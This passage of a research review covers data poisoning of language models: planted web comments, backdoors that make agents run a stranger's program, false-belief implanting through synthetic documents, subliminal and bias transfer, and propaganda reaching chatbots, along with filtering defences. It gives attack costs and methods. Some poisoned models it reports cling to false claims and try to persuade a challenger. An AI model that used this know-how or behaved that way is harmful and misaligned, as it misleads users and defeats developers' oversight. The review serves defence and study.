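For the second, they took stored copies of those pages and replaced real comments with questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. They then ran a program that developers use to extract a page's text and discard menus and other clutter, and it kept 71.9% of the planted comments.

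For the third, they applied the filters behind Dolma 3, an openly documented training dataset. Simple rules, such as those on length and repetition, kept 28.8% of the pages. Language filters kept 40.4% of those, and a quality filter kept 47.1% of what remained. About 5.5% of the pages passed all three stages.

To get 250 comments into the final dataset, an attacker would therefore have to try about 186,000 pages. Automated software could do this, especially since most of the pages have no comment section and the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments.

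The true number of pages is probably higher. Only 23% of the pages with comments let people post without an account, and an attacker who relied on those would have to try about 820,000 pages. Spam filters and moderators would also stop some comments, and the researchers didn't post on real websites to find out how many. The comments were also much shorter than the documents Souly and colleagues used. At about 50 tokens each, 250 comments contain roughly 12,500 tokens, compared with 420,000 in the successful gibberish attack. But attackers with their own websites can skip the first stage and publish pages of any length.

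Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents would outnumber the Wikipedia articles in Dolma 3, which make up 0.067% of that dataset's documents. But to reach that share, an attacker would have to comment on every suitable page in the archive, and each comment would be only a small part of its page.

Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl, so online advertisements seem an unlikely way to plant text there, even though advertisers can place their words on thousands of sites without the owners' approval. Nearly 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because an advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl doesn't run it. When the researchers opened 10,000 pages in a real browser, most of the advertisements loaded in separate frames that the text extraction couldn't read,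 and the little text that did appear came from the advertising networks, not advertisers.

Unwelcome text reaches Common Crawl by other routes. An audit in DFRLab's *AI Poisoning* (2026) found material from the Pravda propaganda network there.

### What planted comments do to a model

Graf and colleagues also tested whether such comments would change a model. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text that included short exchanges favouring one of two competitors, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to a sentence favouring the attacker's choice than to the same sentence with the names swapped. The table shows how much these exchanges raised that figure, in percentage points, compared with a clean model of the same size. Instruction tuning is the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests.

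| Parameters | Before instruction tuning, 0.001% poison | Before instruction tuning, 0.1% poison | After instruction tuning, 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

The amount of poison seems to matter more than the percentage here too. At 0.001%, the effect grew with model size, but the larger models also trained on more text and therefore more poison. At that rate, the 709-million-parameter model trained on about 284,000 poisoned tokens, and its preference moved by 11.1 points. The smallest model trained on a similar number, 260,000, when the rate was ten times higher, and its preference moved by 9.5 points.

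Instruction tuning removed most of the effect in the two largest models. The remaining effect may be partly chance, since it is small and the researchers used only 20 test comparisons for each pair of companies. When the planted text had no labels marking the question and the answer, the largest model kept no preference after tuning.

Hu and colleagues found the opposite, that larger models kept more of the backdoor through post-training. The attacks may differ too much to compare. A preference for Boeing competes with all the other training text about aircraft makers, but clean text is unlikely to contradict an invented rule about how to handle a certain file path. The largest model in either study had 4 billion parameters, so neither result can safely be applied to the leading models.

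### What cheap text adds

The gibberish attack doesn't need a language model, because a few lines of code can pick random tokens. Writing 250 ordinary documents by hand, at ten minutes each, would take about a working week.

A generator makes a much bigger difference to an attack like the one on agents, because writing 500,000 documents at the same pace would take one person about 40 years. Hu and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, write them, combining a list of topics with a list of styles much as NVIDIA's dataset tool combines columns. The documents looked like everyday programming material, such as forum answers and notes on software changes, and mentioned the planted rule as an ordinary fact.

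Stating the rule in prose worked far better than imitating conversations in which an agent obeys the trigger. With the file path as the trigger, the largest model's success rate was 92.7% for plain statements and 3.2% for imitation conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that the statements teach the model a belief, which it can apply in situations that the poison never showed. The same language model wrote both kinds of document, and both covered many topics, so the comparison shows the value of stating the rule in prose but not how much the variety helped.

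Natural prose is also more likely to survive when developers have a language model rewrite web pages for training. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o mini paraphrase poisoned pages in the style of Wikipedia. The paraphrases preserved 1.2% of the gibberish attacks intact, compared with 65.3% of the claims that one thing was better than another. Harmful answers survived in 70.0% of cases, but the trigger meant to elicit them survived in only 6.7%. Rewriting therefore protects well against backdoors that depend on an odd string of characters, but much less against false claims in ordinary language.

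A generator does little to help an attacker get planted text into a training dataset. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 revise its comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had passed the filters, and the survival rate didn't rise significantly. The filters evaluate whole pages, so the wording of one comment matters less than the page around it. At the rate the researchers estimated, an attacker would have to try about 370 million pages to get 500,000 comments into a dataset, and would run out of places to publish long before running out of text.

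Withholding a specialised text generator would therefore do little to prevent poisoning, especially since any capable language model can write the text for the harder attacks. A company that hosts such a model might at least notice a customer asking for half a million documents containing the same strange command.

### Filtering and tracing the data

Hu and colleagues argue that filters would have to catch nearly all the poison, because so little is enough. That is true if the attacker can plant as much as they like. If planting is difficult, even an imperfect filter helps. When a filter removes a share *r* of the poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 in the final dataset must get this many as far as the filter:

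250 / (1 − *r*)

A filter that catches 90% of planted documents raises the number an attacker must plant from 250 to 2,500, and one that catches 99% raises it to 25,000. An attacker using comment sections would have to try about 1.9 million pages instead of 186,000 if a 90% filter were added to the existing ones. Developers can also tolerate losing some clean documents, since their quality filters already discard most of the web.

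Filters that catch 90% of well-written poison may not exist yet. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test that hid 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 clean ones in a dataset of mathematics problems. Most of the filters found none. The best missed more than half and scored 0.378 on a measure that combines missed poison and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. The poisoned examples read like ordinary questions and answers, so filters had little to detect. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) found that poison could survive even when the defender knew exactly how the attack worked and what it was meant to achieve.

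Looking for patterns across a whole dataset may work better than judging each example separately. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for captioned pictures. Poisoned examples must all push the model in the same direction, and the filter detects the relationships this creates between them. It suppressed a range of attacks in tests on 19 configurations, and the defender didn't need to know how much of the data was poisoned. But it also removes some examples from clean datasets, and an attacker who knows how it works may be able to avoid it.

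The bird-name experiment gives another reason to examine the dataset as a whole. A cautious developer might test a suspicious batch of examples by training a small model on it. Clarke and colleagues found that such a batch can look harmless on its own but still create a backdoor once the developer adds clean examples of the same kind.

Developers can also check where a document came from, which doesn't require recognising poison. For image datasets, Carlini and colleagues recommended publishing a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short code calculated from the file that changes if the file does. The maintainers of six datasets adopted the idea. However, harmless changes such as resizing also alter the hash. In one dataset, 2.9 million pictures were still online after five years, but only 1.1 million matched the originals.

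For Wikipedia, they suggested holding each copy for a day before releasing it, so volunteers have time to undo malicious edits. They estimated this would catch about 90% of such edits, compared with 50% after five minutes. Neither remedy suits Common Crawl, which has no trusted original to compare with and no volunteers checking the pages.

Graf and colleagues propose measures for the wider web. Developers could remove comments before training or filter them separately. They could also give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and compare copies of a page from different dates to see what strangers have added. Websites could require accounts or limit how quickly people post. About 85% of the pages with comments run on WordPress, so changing its default settings could block much of this route. Removing comments discards some useful text, but it works against both gibberish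 and fluent prose.

None of this would stop someone who publishes poisoned documents on their own site, and developers can't investigate the owner of every site they use. Hu and colleagues therefore also recommend checking what an agent is about to do. A company can run the agent in an isolated environment, limit what it can change, and require a person to approve risky commands. Whatever the trigger was, the attack on agents succeeds only if the agent downloads and runs a program from a stranger's server, and a company can block that without knowing that the model has a backdoor.

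## False beliefs and hidden biases carried by generated training data

An attacker can try to change what a model tells all its users by training it on text that teaches a false fact or a prejudice. Unlike a backdoor, which stays hidden until someone uses the trigger, this training may cause the model to mislead a person who asks an ordinary question, even though each training document looked harmless on its own.

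### Teaching a model a false fact

Researchers teach models false facts through synthetic document fine-tuning. One language model writes thousands of varied texts that treat a claim as true, and another model trains on them as if they were ordinary web pages. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) presented the method as a safety tool that could, for example, replace a model's knowledge of dangerous subjects with errors. Developers can also use the method with accurate documents. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on texts about how they should behave, which substantially reduced misbehaviour when the models worked as agents.

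The process starts with several paragraphs describing a world in which the false claim is true. One such claim was that bakers should bake cakes at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. A language model draws key facts from these paragraphs and lists the kinds of document that might mention each one, such as a textbook or a news article. It then plans specific documents, writes several versions of each, and revises them to make them more realistic and consistent.

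In this research, a model "believes" a claim if it behaves as if the claim were true in many situations. Wang and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on 40,000 documents and found that it believed most false claims, but not the most absurd ones. After training on documents about a false law of gravity, the model used that law to solve physics problems. But when asked to choose between the true and false laws, it picked the true one.

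Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested 24 false claims on Llama 3.3 70B, a larger open-weight model. They again used 40,000 documents for each claim, averaging about 500 tokens, and mixed in the same number of ordinary web pages. Generating the documents cost about $80 per claim with Claude 3.5 Haiku and $16 with a cheaper model, GPT-4.1 Nano. A person writing one claim's documents by hand, at ten minutes each, would need more than three years of full-time work.

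Fewer than 40,000 documents may be enough. Slocum and colleagues also tried 500, 2,000 and 10,000, and the false belief typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000. For the more plausible claims, repeating 2,000 documents many times worked about as well as using 40,000 different ones, and would cut the cost with Claude 3.5 Haiku to about $4. For one absurd claim, using the repeated documents instead of 40,000 different ones lowered the share of answers that agreed with it from 80% to 50%.

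Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but changed how many different prompts had produced them. Using more prompts hardly affected the model's answers to direct questions, but it made the model much more likely to use the claim in related tasks, such as writing software for an oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The documents' apparent authority mattered little, since replacing invented experts with famous ones, or removing experts altogether, made no clear difference.

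These numbers don't show how many documents an outsider would have to plant on the web. Half the documents in the fine-tuning data supported the false claim, a share no outsider could reach in pretraining data. Even 2,000 documents is eight times the number Souly and colleagues needed for their gibberish backdoor. At the survival rate Graf and colleagues estimated for planted comments, an attacker would have to try about 1.5 million pages to plant that many. An attacker could more easily fine-tune an open-weight model on the documents and publish the altered version under an innocent description, because they would then control all the new training data.

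### How firmly the belief holds

Slocum and colleagues tested whether models trained on a false claim would give it up when challenged. They told a model that it had just been trained on something false and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. This only slightly reduced the share of answers that agreed with the claim. In another test, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the claim over four turns, pointing out the contradictions it led to. The models usually stuck to the claim, and some tried to persuade Claude that it was true. Models that had only read the claim in a prompt gave it up much more often.

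Longer reasoning had almost no effect either. Slocum and colleagues trained a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, on six false claims and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. In one answer, the model cited 350°F as common advice for cakes but still answered 450°F. Both models are older than today's leading ones, which may be better at detecting contradictions. Within the range tested, however, larger models were no less susceptible to the method than smaller ones.

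Teaching a model a new false claim normally takes another round of training. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, looked for a way to avoid this retraining. They had a language model invent about 10,000 false facts and write 200 to 500 documents for each. They then trained Qwen3-8B on the documents, with the relevant false fact in a labelled space at the start of each one. Afterwards, they put a new false fact in that space and checked whether the model acted on it without mentioning where it came from.

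The original model did so 9% of the time on simple questions, compared with 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The original model often went along with a false fact too, but it almost always gave the prompt as its source, so the training mainly removed the clue that would have warned a user. The person supplying the falsehood also has to control the model's instructions, as a company running a chatbot does. Beliefs supplied this way were weaker than those from training on a single claim. The model backed down more often when a user asked whether it was sure and then cited authorities who disagreed.

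Training can change a model's opinions and behavior as well as its factual beliefs. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026), training on liberal or conservative conversations shifted models politically. The shift was weaker on subjects further from the training topics, but it still affected a task that measured gender bias. Anthropic found that training on documents that described a model as habitually cheating or never cheating could change how often the trained model cheated, even though the documents contained no examples of cheating.

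### From a false answer to a wrong decision

A model that repeats a falsehood when asked about it may not rely on it elsewhere. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) used a game to measure this difference. They trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", using 1,000 statements for each country. They trained a second copy of each model on the same number of true statements to separate the effect of the falsehood from that of further training.

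The game uses a board of eight city cards, including the true capital and the false one. The trained model can't see the board. It answers seven questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?", with a different four cities each time. A fixed rule then picks the card that best fits the seven answers. Four of the questions separate the true capital from the false one. The false card can win only if the model's answers match the falsehood on at least three of those four, or on two if a tie-break favors the false card, so an occasional mistake isn't enough.

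The table gives averages over five runs. "True" and "false" refer to the statements used in training.

| Model | False capital chosen when asked directly, after false training | False capital chosen in the game, true / false | Correct capital chosen in the game, true / false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% / 21.3% | 56.5% / 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6% / 5.6% | 88.7% / 85.1% |
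| Qwen2.5 3B | 97.2% | 1.8% / 4.9% | 91.4% / 87.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.4% | 2.4% / 6.8% | 84.7% / 79.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 1.1% / 2.8% | 95.8% / 88.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6% | 3.1% / 13.4% | 88.1% / 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 99.6% | 0.3% / 2.7% | 99.4% / 96.1% |
| Kimi Linear 48B | 95.8% | 2.6% / 6.4% | 84.2% / 78.9% |

When asked directly, the models chose the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time. In the game, training on the false capital raised the share of false choices by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. The forgiving rule doesn't fully explain this gap, because the smallest model answered in line with the false capital on only 42.4% of individual questions that distinguished the two capitals, compared with 27% to 29% after training on the true one.

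Training on false data also caused other mistakes. Gemma's accuracy fell by 26.4 points, but it chose the false answer only 10.3 points more often. A mixture of true and false answers can point to a third city that matches neither, so some of the damage looks like ordinary error.

The shift in decisions may be small partly because the training text was simple. Tian and Rizoiu used sentences built from templates, while Slocum and colleagues found that training on varied documents leads a model to apply a false claim more widely. If the same is true in the game, using a language model to write varied training text could make a falsehood affect the trained model's decisions as well as what it repeats. Running the game on models trained with varied documents would test this.

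A correct answer can also hide a problem. In a version with 500 statements per country, the two smallest models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. But those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the smallest model switched from the true capital to the false one, and 12 of the 18 for the next size up. Two models trained on true statements differed in this way on only about three boards at the smallest size and one or two at the next.

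Correcting a false belief doesn't always repair the decisions that depend on it. In one experiment, Tian and Rizoiu replaced true statements with false ones, then trained the model on the truth. The model again chose the true capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons, but it won the game only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than picking a card at random. It rarely chose the false capital, but its answers carried little information. A model never trained on the false statements won 88.4% of the time after the same corrective training. When the false statements had appeared alongside true ones, the corrected model still won 82.7% of the time. Each result comes from three runs of one model, so the severe damage may depend on how the researchers set up the training.

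### What a model kept from the bushfire posts

The same researchers also used a real piece of misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook users claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had taken legal action against 183 people but charged only 24 with deliberately lighting fires.

Tian and Rizoiu trained Qwen3.5 on the misleading posts, on corrected versions of them, or on neutral text. The posts made up 1.76% of the training tokens. The researchers then asked for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, using 12 prompts in each of three runs. The claim that people had been arrested for arson appeared in 15 of 36 answers after training on the misleading posts, 3 of 36 after corrected training and 1 of 36 after neutral training. Thirteen of the 15 came from the ten prompts that never mentioned arson. The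 number varied widely between the three runs, which produced 5, 2 and 8 of these answers.

Only seven of the 15 answers gave the number 183. Others gave 133, 18 or 13, so a developer who searched the output for 183 would have missed more than half of the false accounts. To find out whether the number or the wording had caused the false accounts, the researchers rewrote the posts, changing each separately. Posts that described "arrests for arson" but gave the correct number, 24, led to false claims of arrests in 58.3% of answers. Posts that gave the false number but accurately described the charges led to no false claims of arrests, although the model repeated 183 in 41.7% of answers.

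In a separate test, the researchers asked the models how many people police had charged, then checked whether someone relying on the answer would decide correctly if they had to act once the number passed 50 or 100. With more training, the models almost stopped answering 183, but wrong decisions rose from 78 to 86 out of 96 because the models gave other numbers that were also too high. Neutral training led to 68 wrong decisions, so the misleading posts probably caused only a minority of the errors.

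An earlier study by Alber and colleagues, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), also tested more than answers to set questions, according to Tian and Rizoiu. The researchers compared poisoned models with unpoisoned ones and used blinded clinical review to judge how harmful the generated passages were. This matters in medicine because a model could answer exam questions about a drug correctly and still give a patient dangerous advice about it.

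### Preferences passed on through numbers

In all these experiments, a reader could in principle find the false claim in the training text. But in subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a model picks up a trait from text that has no visible connection to that trait. Willison (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, describes a model with a preference for owls that continued lists of numbers. After GPT-4.1 was trained on those lists, its favourite animal changed from the dolphin to the owl.

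Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open-weight models. They instructed one copy of a model, the teacher, to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They kept only answers that consisted entirely of numbers and separators. They trained another copy, the student, on 10,000 of these answers without showing it the instruction, then asked it about its favourite animal.

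This probably happens because the instruction slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks. When a student learns to copy those choices, some of the parameter changes that reproduce the numbers also reproduce the preference for the animal.

The effect depended heavily on the type of fine-tuning. In Qwen2.5 7B, a preference for cats transferred most strongly with LoRA fine-tuning at rank 8, and a preference for eagles at rank 64. Both transferred less strongly at higher and lower ranks, and not at all when the researchers fine-tuned all the model's parameters. A preference for dolphins didn't transfer at any rank.

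The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message. Qwen's default system prompt identifies the model as Qwen. When the researchers used this prompt in both training and testing, with a rank of 32, the student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers, up from 8.9% before training. When they tested without a system prompt, the figure was 12.9%. Changing the name to ChatGPT in both stages raised it as high as 97.9%.

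Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is too fragile to pass on behaviour dependably. Their evidence is strong for the open-weight models they tested. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the evidence is less clear for GPT-4.1, in which Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect.

### Social bias hidden in stories and code

*Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether stories and computer code could carry social prejudice. Prejudice does more harm than a fondness for owls, and developers are more likely to train models on stories and code than on lists of random numbers.

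The teacher model was first trained on about 6,000 examples of subtly dangerous advice about extreme sports to make it less safe. It then received a stereotype as an instruction, such as that men are naturally better leaders, and wrote stories or code on ordinary subjects. A filter removed every text that mentioned the stereotyped group, and a language model then removed any that referred to it indirectly. The student model trained on the remaining texts, which for stories numbered at most 3,700.

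To measure prejudice, the researchers used questions that the model couldn't answer from the information given, such as who had probably committed a crime. The correct answer was always "unknown". They scored each model as follows:

bias score = *b* × (1 − accuracy) × 100

Here *b* measures how strongly the model's answers lean towards the stereotype, and accuracy is the share of questions the model correctly leaves open. Training on the stories raised the score by an average of 25.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 19.5 for Mistral 7B and 16.4 for OLMo 2 7B. Training on code raised it by an average of 7.9 points across the three models.

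These averages use the stage of training at which each bias was strongest, so they show the attack's largest effects. For example, Llama's bias against Muslims rose by 46.3 points at its peak, but by 31.7 at an earlier stage. Its average bias score for other religions fell by 3.0 points at that earlier stage, so the effect was specific to the chosen group. Scores on tests of reasoning and programming barely changed.

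The bias also appeared in free writing. GPT-4o classified about a fifth of Llama's answers on race, religion and poverty as biased before training, and the share rose by 26.4 to 61.6 percentage points afterwards, depending on the subject. Training on stories from a teacher model given the opposite instruction, such as that poor people are diligent, shifted Llama's answers by less than five points. The method therefore seems to work mainly by strengthening prejudices the model had already learned in pretraining.

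Several conditions had to hold:

- The teacher had to be unsafe. Stories from an ordinary teacher lowered Llama's average bias score by 3.4 points.
- The teacher also needed the biased instruction. Without it, the unsafe teacher's stories raised the score by only 4.7 points, with no particular group singled out.
- The teacher and the student had to be compatible. Mistral's score rose by 19.3 points with data from its own family of models and by 6.6 with data from Llama. OLMo's rose by 13.5 points with its own data and fell by 2.7 with Llama's.
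- The text had to leave room for choice. Solutions to mathematics problems never raised the score by more than 2.5 points.

Cho and colleagues consider these conditions easy to meet. That is true for an attacker who knows which model the victim will train, since many developers start from the same few open-weight models. An attacker who publishes a dataset for anyone to use would have much less control over the result.

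Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, but the model showed the largest average effect in the study of social bias. Differences in the studies' designs could explain this. A story offers far more ways to express prejudice than a list of numbers does, for instance through which characters succeed and which turn out to be criminals. The filters may have missed some of this, so the student may have learned part of the bias from the meaning of the stories. The smaller effect of code is harder to explain that way.

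### Poison that spreads from model to model

Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* that a model poisoned by ordinary methods rarely writes poisoned training data for the next one. They poisoned Llama 3 8B in several ways and had it answer ordinary questions to create a new dataset. At most about 1% of the answers contained the planted material, and usually far fewer did, even when the attack on the first model worked almost every time.

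Developers who generate training data with a poisoned model rarely ask it about the poisoned subject. In four comparisons with large collections of questions, at most 0.24% of the questions concerned a subject that the researchers had poisoned. If an attacker has taught a model to praise one politician, most requests for help with mathematics or cooking won't prompt that praise. Adding more poison to the model doesn't change how often the subject comes up, because the attacker doesn't choose the questions.

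Liang and colleagues then redesigned the poison so that the model would insert the planted message into answers on unrelated subjects. In many tests, more than half of the first model's answers contained the message, although only 2% of its training examples had been poisoned. A second model trained on those answers was affected about as strongly as the first.

Spreading the message this way makes it easier to notice. If half the answers in a dataset praise the same politician, a developer who reads 20 of them will almost certainly see the problem. The attack is most dangerous when nobody reads the data, or when the message is bland enough to pass for a stylistic habit.

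### Decline without an attacker

Generated data can also damage a model by accident. Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety that can occur when models train on the output of earlier models. Unusual words and cases tend to disappear first, since a model produces them less often than people do, and each generation then has less variety to learn from. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) lists model collapse and security risks as separate dangers of synthetic data.

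Adding plenty of human-written text to the training data can help preserve variety, but it doesn't necessarily stop a model from learning a false claim. Slocum and colleagues combined their false documents with an equal number of real web pages, and the models still learned the claims. In some of Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, further training on text that left out the affected countries even made false answers more common.

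A developer could mistake ordinary forgetting for poisoning. After Tian and Rizoiu trained Qwen3.5 on false capitals, its score on a broad knowledge test fell by 4.39 points. A copy trained on true capitals lost nearly as much, so the falsehoods accounted for only 0.31 points, which could be chance. Most of the decline came from the extra training, which made the model forget some of what it had known. A score on such a test, high or low, is therefore weak evidence of whether a model has been poisoned.

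### Screening generated datasets

Filters that check one example at a time work poorly here too. Cho and colleagues' biased stories had already passed two of them. Liang and colleagues tried a filter that looks for sudden changes in how predictable the text is. It found 87% of the crudely inserted messages but as few as 29% of the well-disguised ones, and it wrongly flagged 13.6% of clean examples.

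Cho and colleagues propose a statistical test of the whole dataset. It relies on log-linearity, a rough regularity in how instructions change the probability of a model's answers. If a teacher wrote the data under a biased instruction, then giving a model that instruction should make the data slightly more probable. For each example, the test calculates

*w* = log *p*(answer | question, biased statement) − log *p*(answer | question)

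The developer averages *w* over the dataset and repeats the calculation with 20 neutral statements of the same form. For example, the control for a statement that Muslims are inherently violent is that volcanoes are inherently powerful. The final score is

*z* = (average for the biased statement − average for the controls) / standard deviation of the controls

The test flags a dataset if *z* is above 3. It flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets and none of 12 neutral ones. It flagged all six datasets with a religious bias but only one of six with a gender bias, and generally did better with stories than with code. Twelve neutral datasets are too few to show that false alarms are rare, since a test that wrongly flags one neutral dataset in five could still pass all 12 by luck.

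The developer must also know which prejudice to look for. Someone who tried a thousand statements on a clean dataset could expect up to about five false alarms. The test also requires the model that wrote the data, because using a different family of models produced false alarms on neutral data. A company that generates its own data can meet this condition, but one that downloads a dataset of unknown origin may not.

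Another approach is to examine the trained model. Slocum and colleagues taught Llama 3.1 8B 20 false facts and 20 true ones, then trained a simple classifier to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal state. It recognised most of the false facts, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. These were the most plausible falsehoods, and probably the most useful to a propagandist.

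Developers can also test a model on the tasks people will give it and compare the results with those of a model trained on clean data. In the bushfire experiment, for example, Tian and Rizoiu asked models for a public briefing. Seven of nine answers from the models trained on misleading posts contained the false story about arson arrests, while none from the other models did.

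## Does cheap tailored content mislead more people?

To mislead people, a propagandist has to produce material, get people to see it and change what they believe. Similarly, a model that has learned a false claim misleads only people who ask about it and believe the answer. Targeted generators have made producing the material very cheap, but it would take separate evidence to show that they also help propagandists reach and persuade people.

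### Propaganda for web crawlers

The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, concluded that the network seemed aimed more at chatbots than at human readers.

In April 2026 the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) published *Pravda in the pipeline*, an audit of the Common Crawl web archive. It found that the archive held roughly 40,000 pages from the Pravda network's English-language site by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. The site publishes a directory of its pages, which makes them easier to crawl.

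The researchers tested whether propaganda in the archive reaches models by giving Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model, the opening of an article and checking whether it could supply the rest. The model reproduced almost word for word a 2023 article by the Russian broadcaster RT that spread a false story about biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The model also reproduced a press release from Chinese state television. The model's training data ended in December 2023, before the Pravda network published most of its articles, so the researchers couldn't test whether models had learned those.

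A model won't necessarily reproduce a site's content just because Common Crawl archived the site. The archive held nearly 10,000 pages from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian campaign, but the researchers couldn't get Llama to reproduce any of its content. Many pages from a Chinese network called Glassbridge reached the archive without their text, because they load it with code that the crawler doesn't run.

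The evidence doesn't justify DFRLab's confidence that the Pravda pages will "almost certainly" skew future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. A single monthly release of Common Crawl contains about 2 billion pages, so 40,000 Pravda pages would be 0.002% of one release. If they passed a developer's filters at the 5.5% rate that Graf and colleagues measured for pages with comments, about 2,200 would remain, spread over many stories. Slocum and colleagues typically needed at least that many documents to implant a single false claim. The finding that 250 documents can plant a gibberish backdoor is a poor comparison, because many other articles contradict Russian claims about Ukraine. The risk is probably greater in languages with less text to compete with the propaganda.

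A model that can recite an article also won't necessarily present it as true. It might complete the RT story from its first sentence and still label the story false when a user asks about it.

### A hot-dog championship that never took place

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article for his own website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. He ranked himself first, based on a South Dakota championship he had invented. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI summaries above Google's search results were repeating the ranking. Germain reported that Claude wasn't fooled (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *Poisoning AI Training Data*).

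Despite that title, the hoax almost certainly worked through live web search, not training. Developers take months to collect data, train a model and release it, so a day-old page couldn't have reached users through training. The chatbot looks up pages that match the question, adds their text to its prompt and writes an answer from them, which is conditioning with the web page as the example.

Whether a chatbot found a falsehood through web search or learned it in training affects how long the falsehood lasts and who can remove it. If Germain deleted his page, chatbots would eventually stop finding it, and a developer could block the site from search results immediately. But a model that had learned the ranking in training could keep repeating it after the page was gone. Asking the question again with web search off is a simple but imperfect way to check which happened.

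The hoax also worked because it had little competition. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* noted that Google's data showed no measurable interest in the subject, which made it easy for one page to dominate. A Business Insider reporter published a rival ranking with herself first, but it failed. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain suggested that a few blog posts and his BBC article about the hoax had strengthened his claim, even though the BBC article said it was untrue.

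Germain didn't need a generator to write one page, but a generator would be much more useful to someone who wanted to answer a thousand questions that nobody else had written about.

### How often chatbots repeat state propaganda

Researchers have run several tests of this kind, with very different results. In early 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, tested ten chatbots on claims from the Pravda network. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues then ran a smaller test, reported in *LLMs grooming or data voids* (2025), that challenged NewsGuard's conclusions. A Ukrainian report, InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026), describes how the British think tank Demos tested claims from a Russian organisation under European Union sanctions that year. The American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard to test false stories from Russia, China and Iran for *We tested how AI chatbots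 would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) chose subjects with little or no mainstream coverage for *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026).

| Test | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 2025 | 15 claims from the Pravda network, ten chatbots | Chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | 13 prompts on Kremlin-linked claims, four chatbots | 5% of answers repeated disinformation |
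| Demos, 2026 | 3,000 answers from five models | About one in six supported the claims; 52% rebutted them |
| NPR, 2026 | 30 questions on 15 false stories, six chatbots | About three-quarters of answers debunked the story |
| GDI, 2026 | 128 answers from each of two models on contested or false claims | 70% and 71% repeated the claims |

The choice of questions probably explains much of the range. In the test by Alyukov and colleagues, 8% of answers referred to Kremlin-linked websites, according to a University of Technology Sydney article (UTS, 2025). The website Pulse Z reported that most of those answers mentioned the sites to debunk their claims, and that they mainly concerned subjects established news outlets had barely covered. The researchers call these gaps in coverage data voids. They argue that NewsGuard's result depended on specific questions about obscure subjects, and that a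 chatbot citing a dubious site may have found nothing better.

Riddle, a website about Russian affairs, replied that the two findings are compatible, because propaganda works best where reliable reporting is scarce. The remedy still depends on the cause. If a propagandist has changed the model, the developer has to change it back, but if the problem is a data void, meaning a lack of reliable reporting, a few good articles may be enough. NPR describes research that supports this, in which chatbots gave more inaccurate answers when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones rare. But propagandists can create a void by inventing an event, because no honest outlet will have reported it. GDI tested the conditions that suit propagandists best, so its figures of around 70% don't apply to ordinary questions about the news.

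The NPR test also used strict scoring. An answer counted as a debunking only if it began correctly, examined the claim accurately and reached the right conclusion. Half the questions were worded as if the false story were true, such as one about why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Google objected that people rarely ask such questions and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links.

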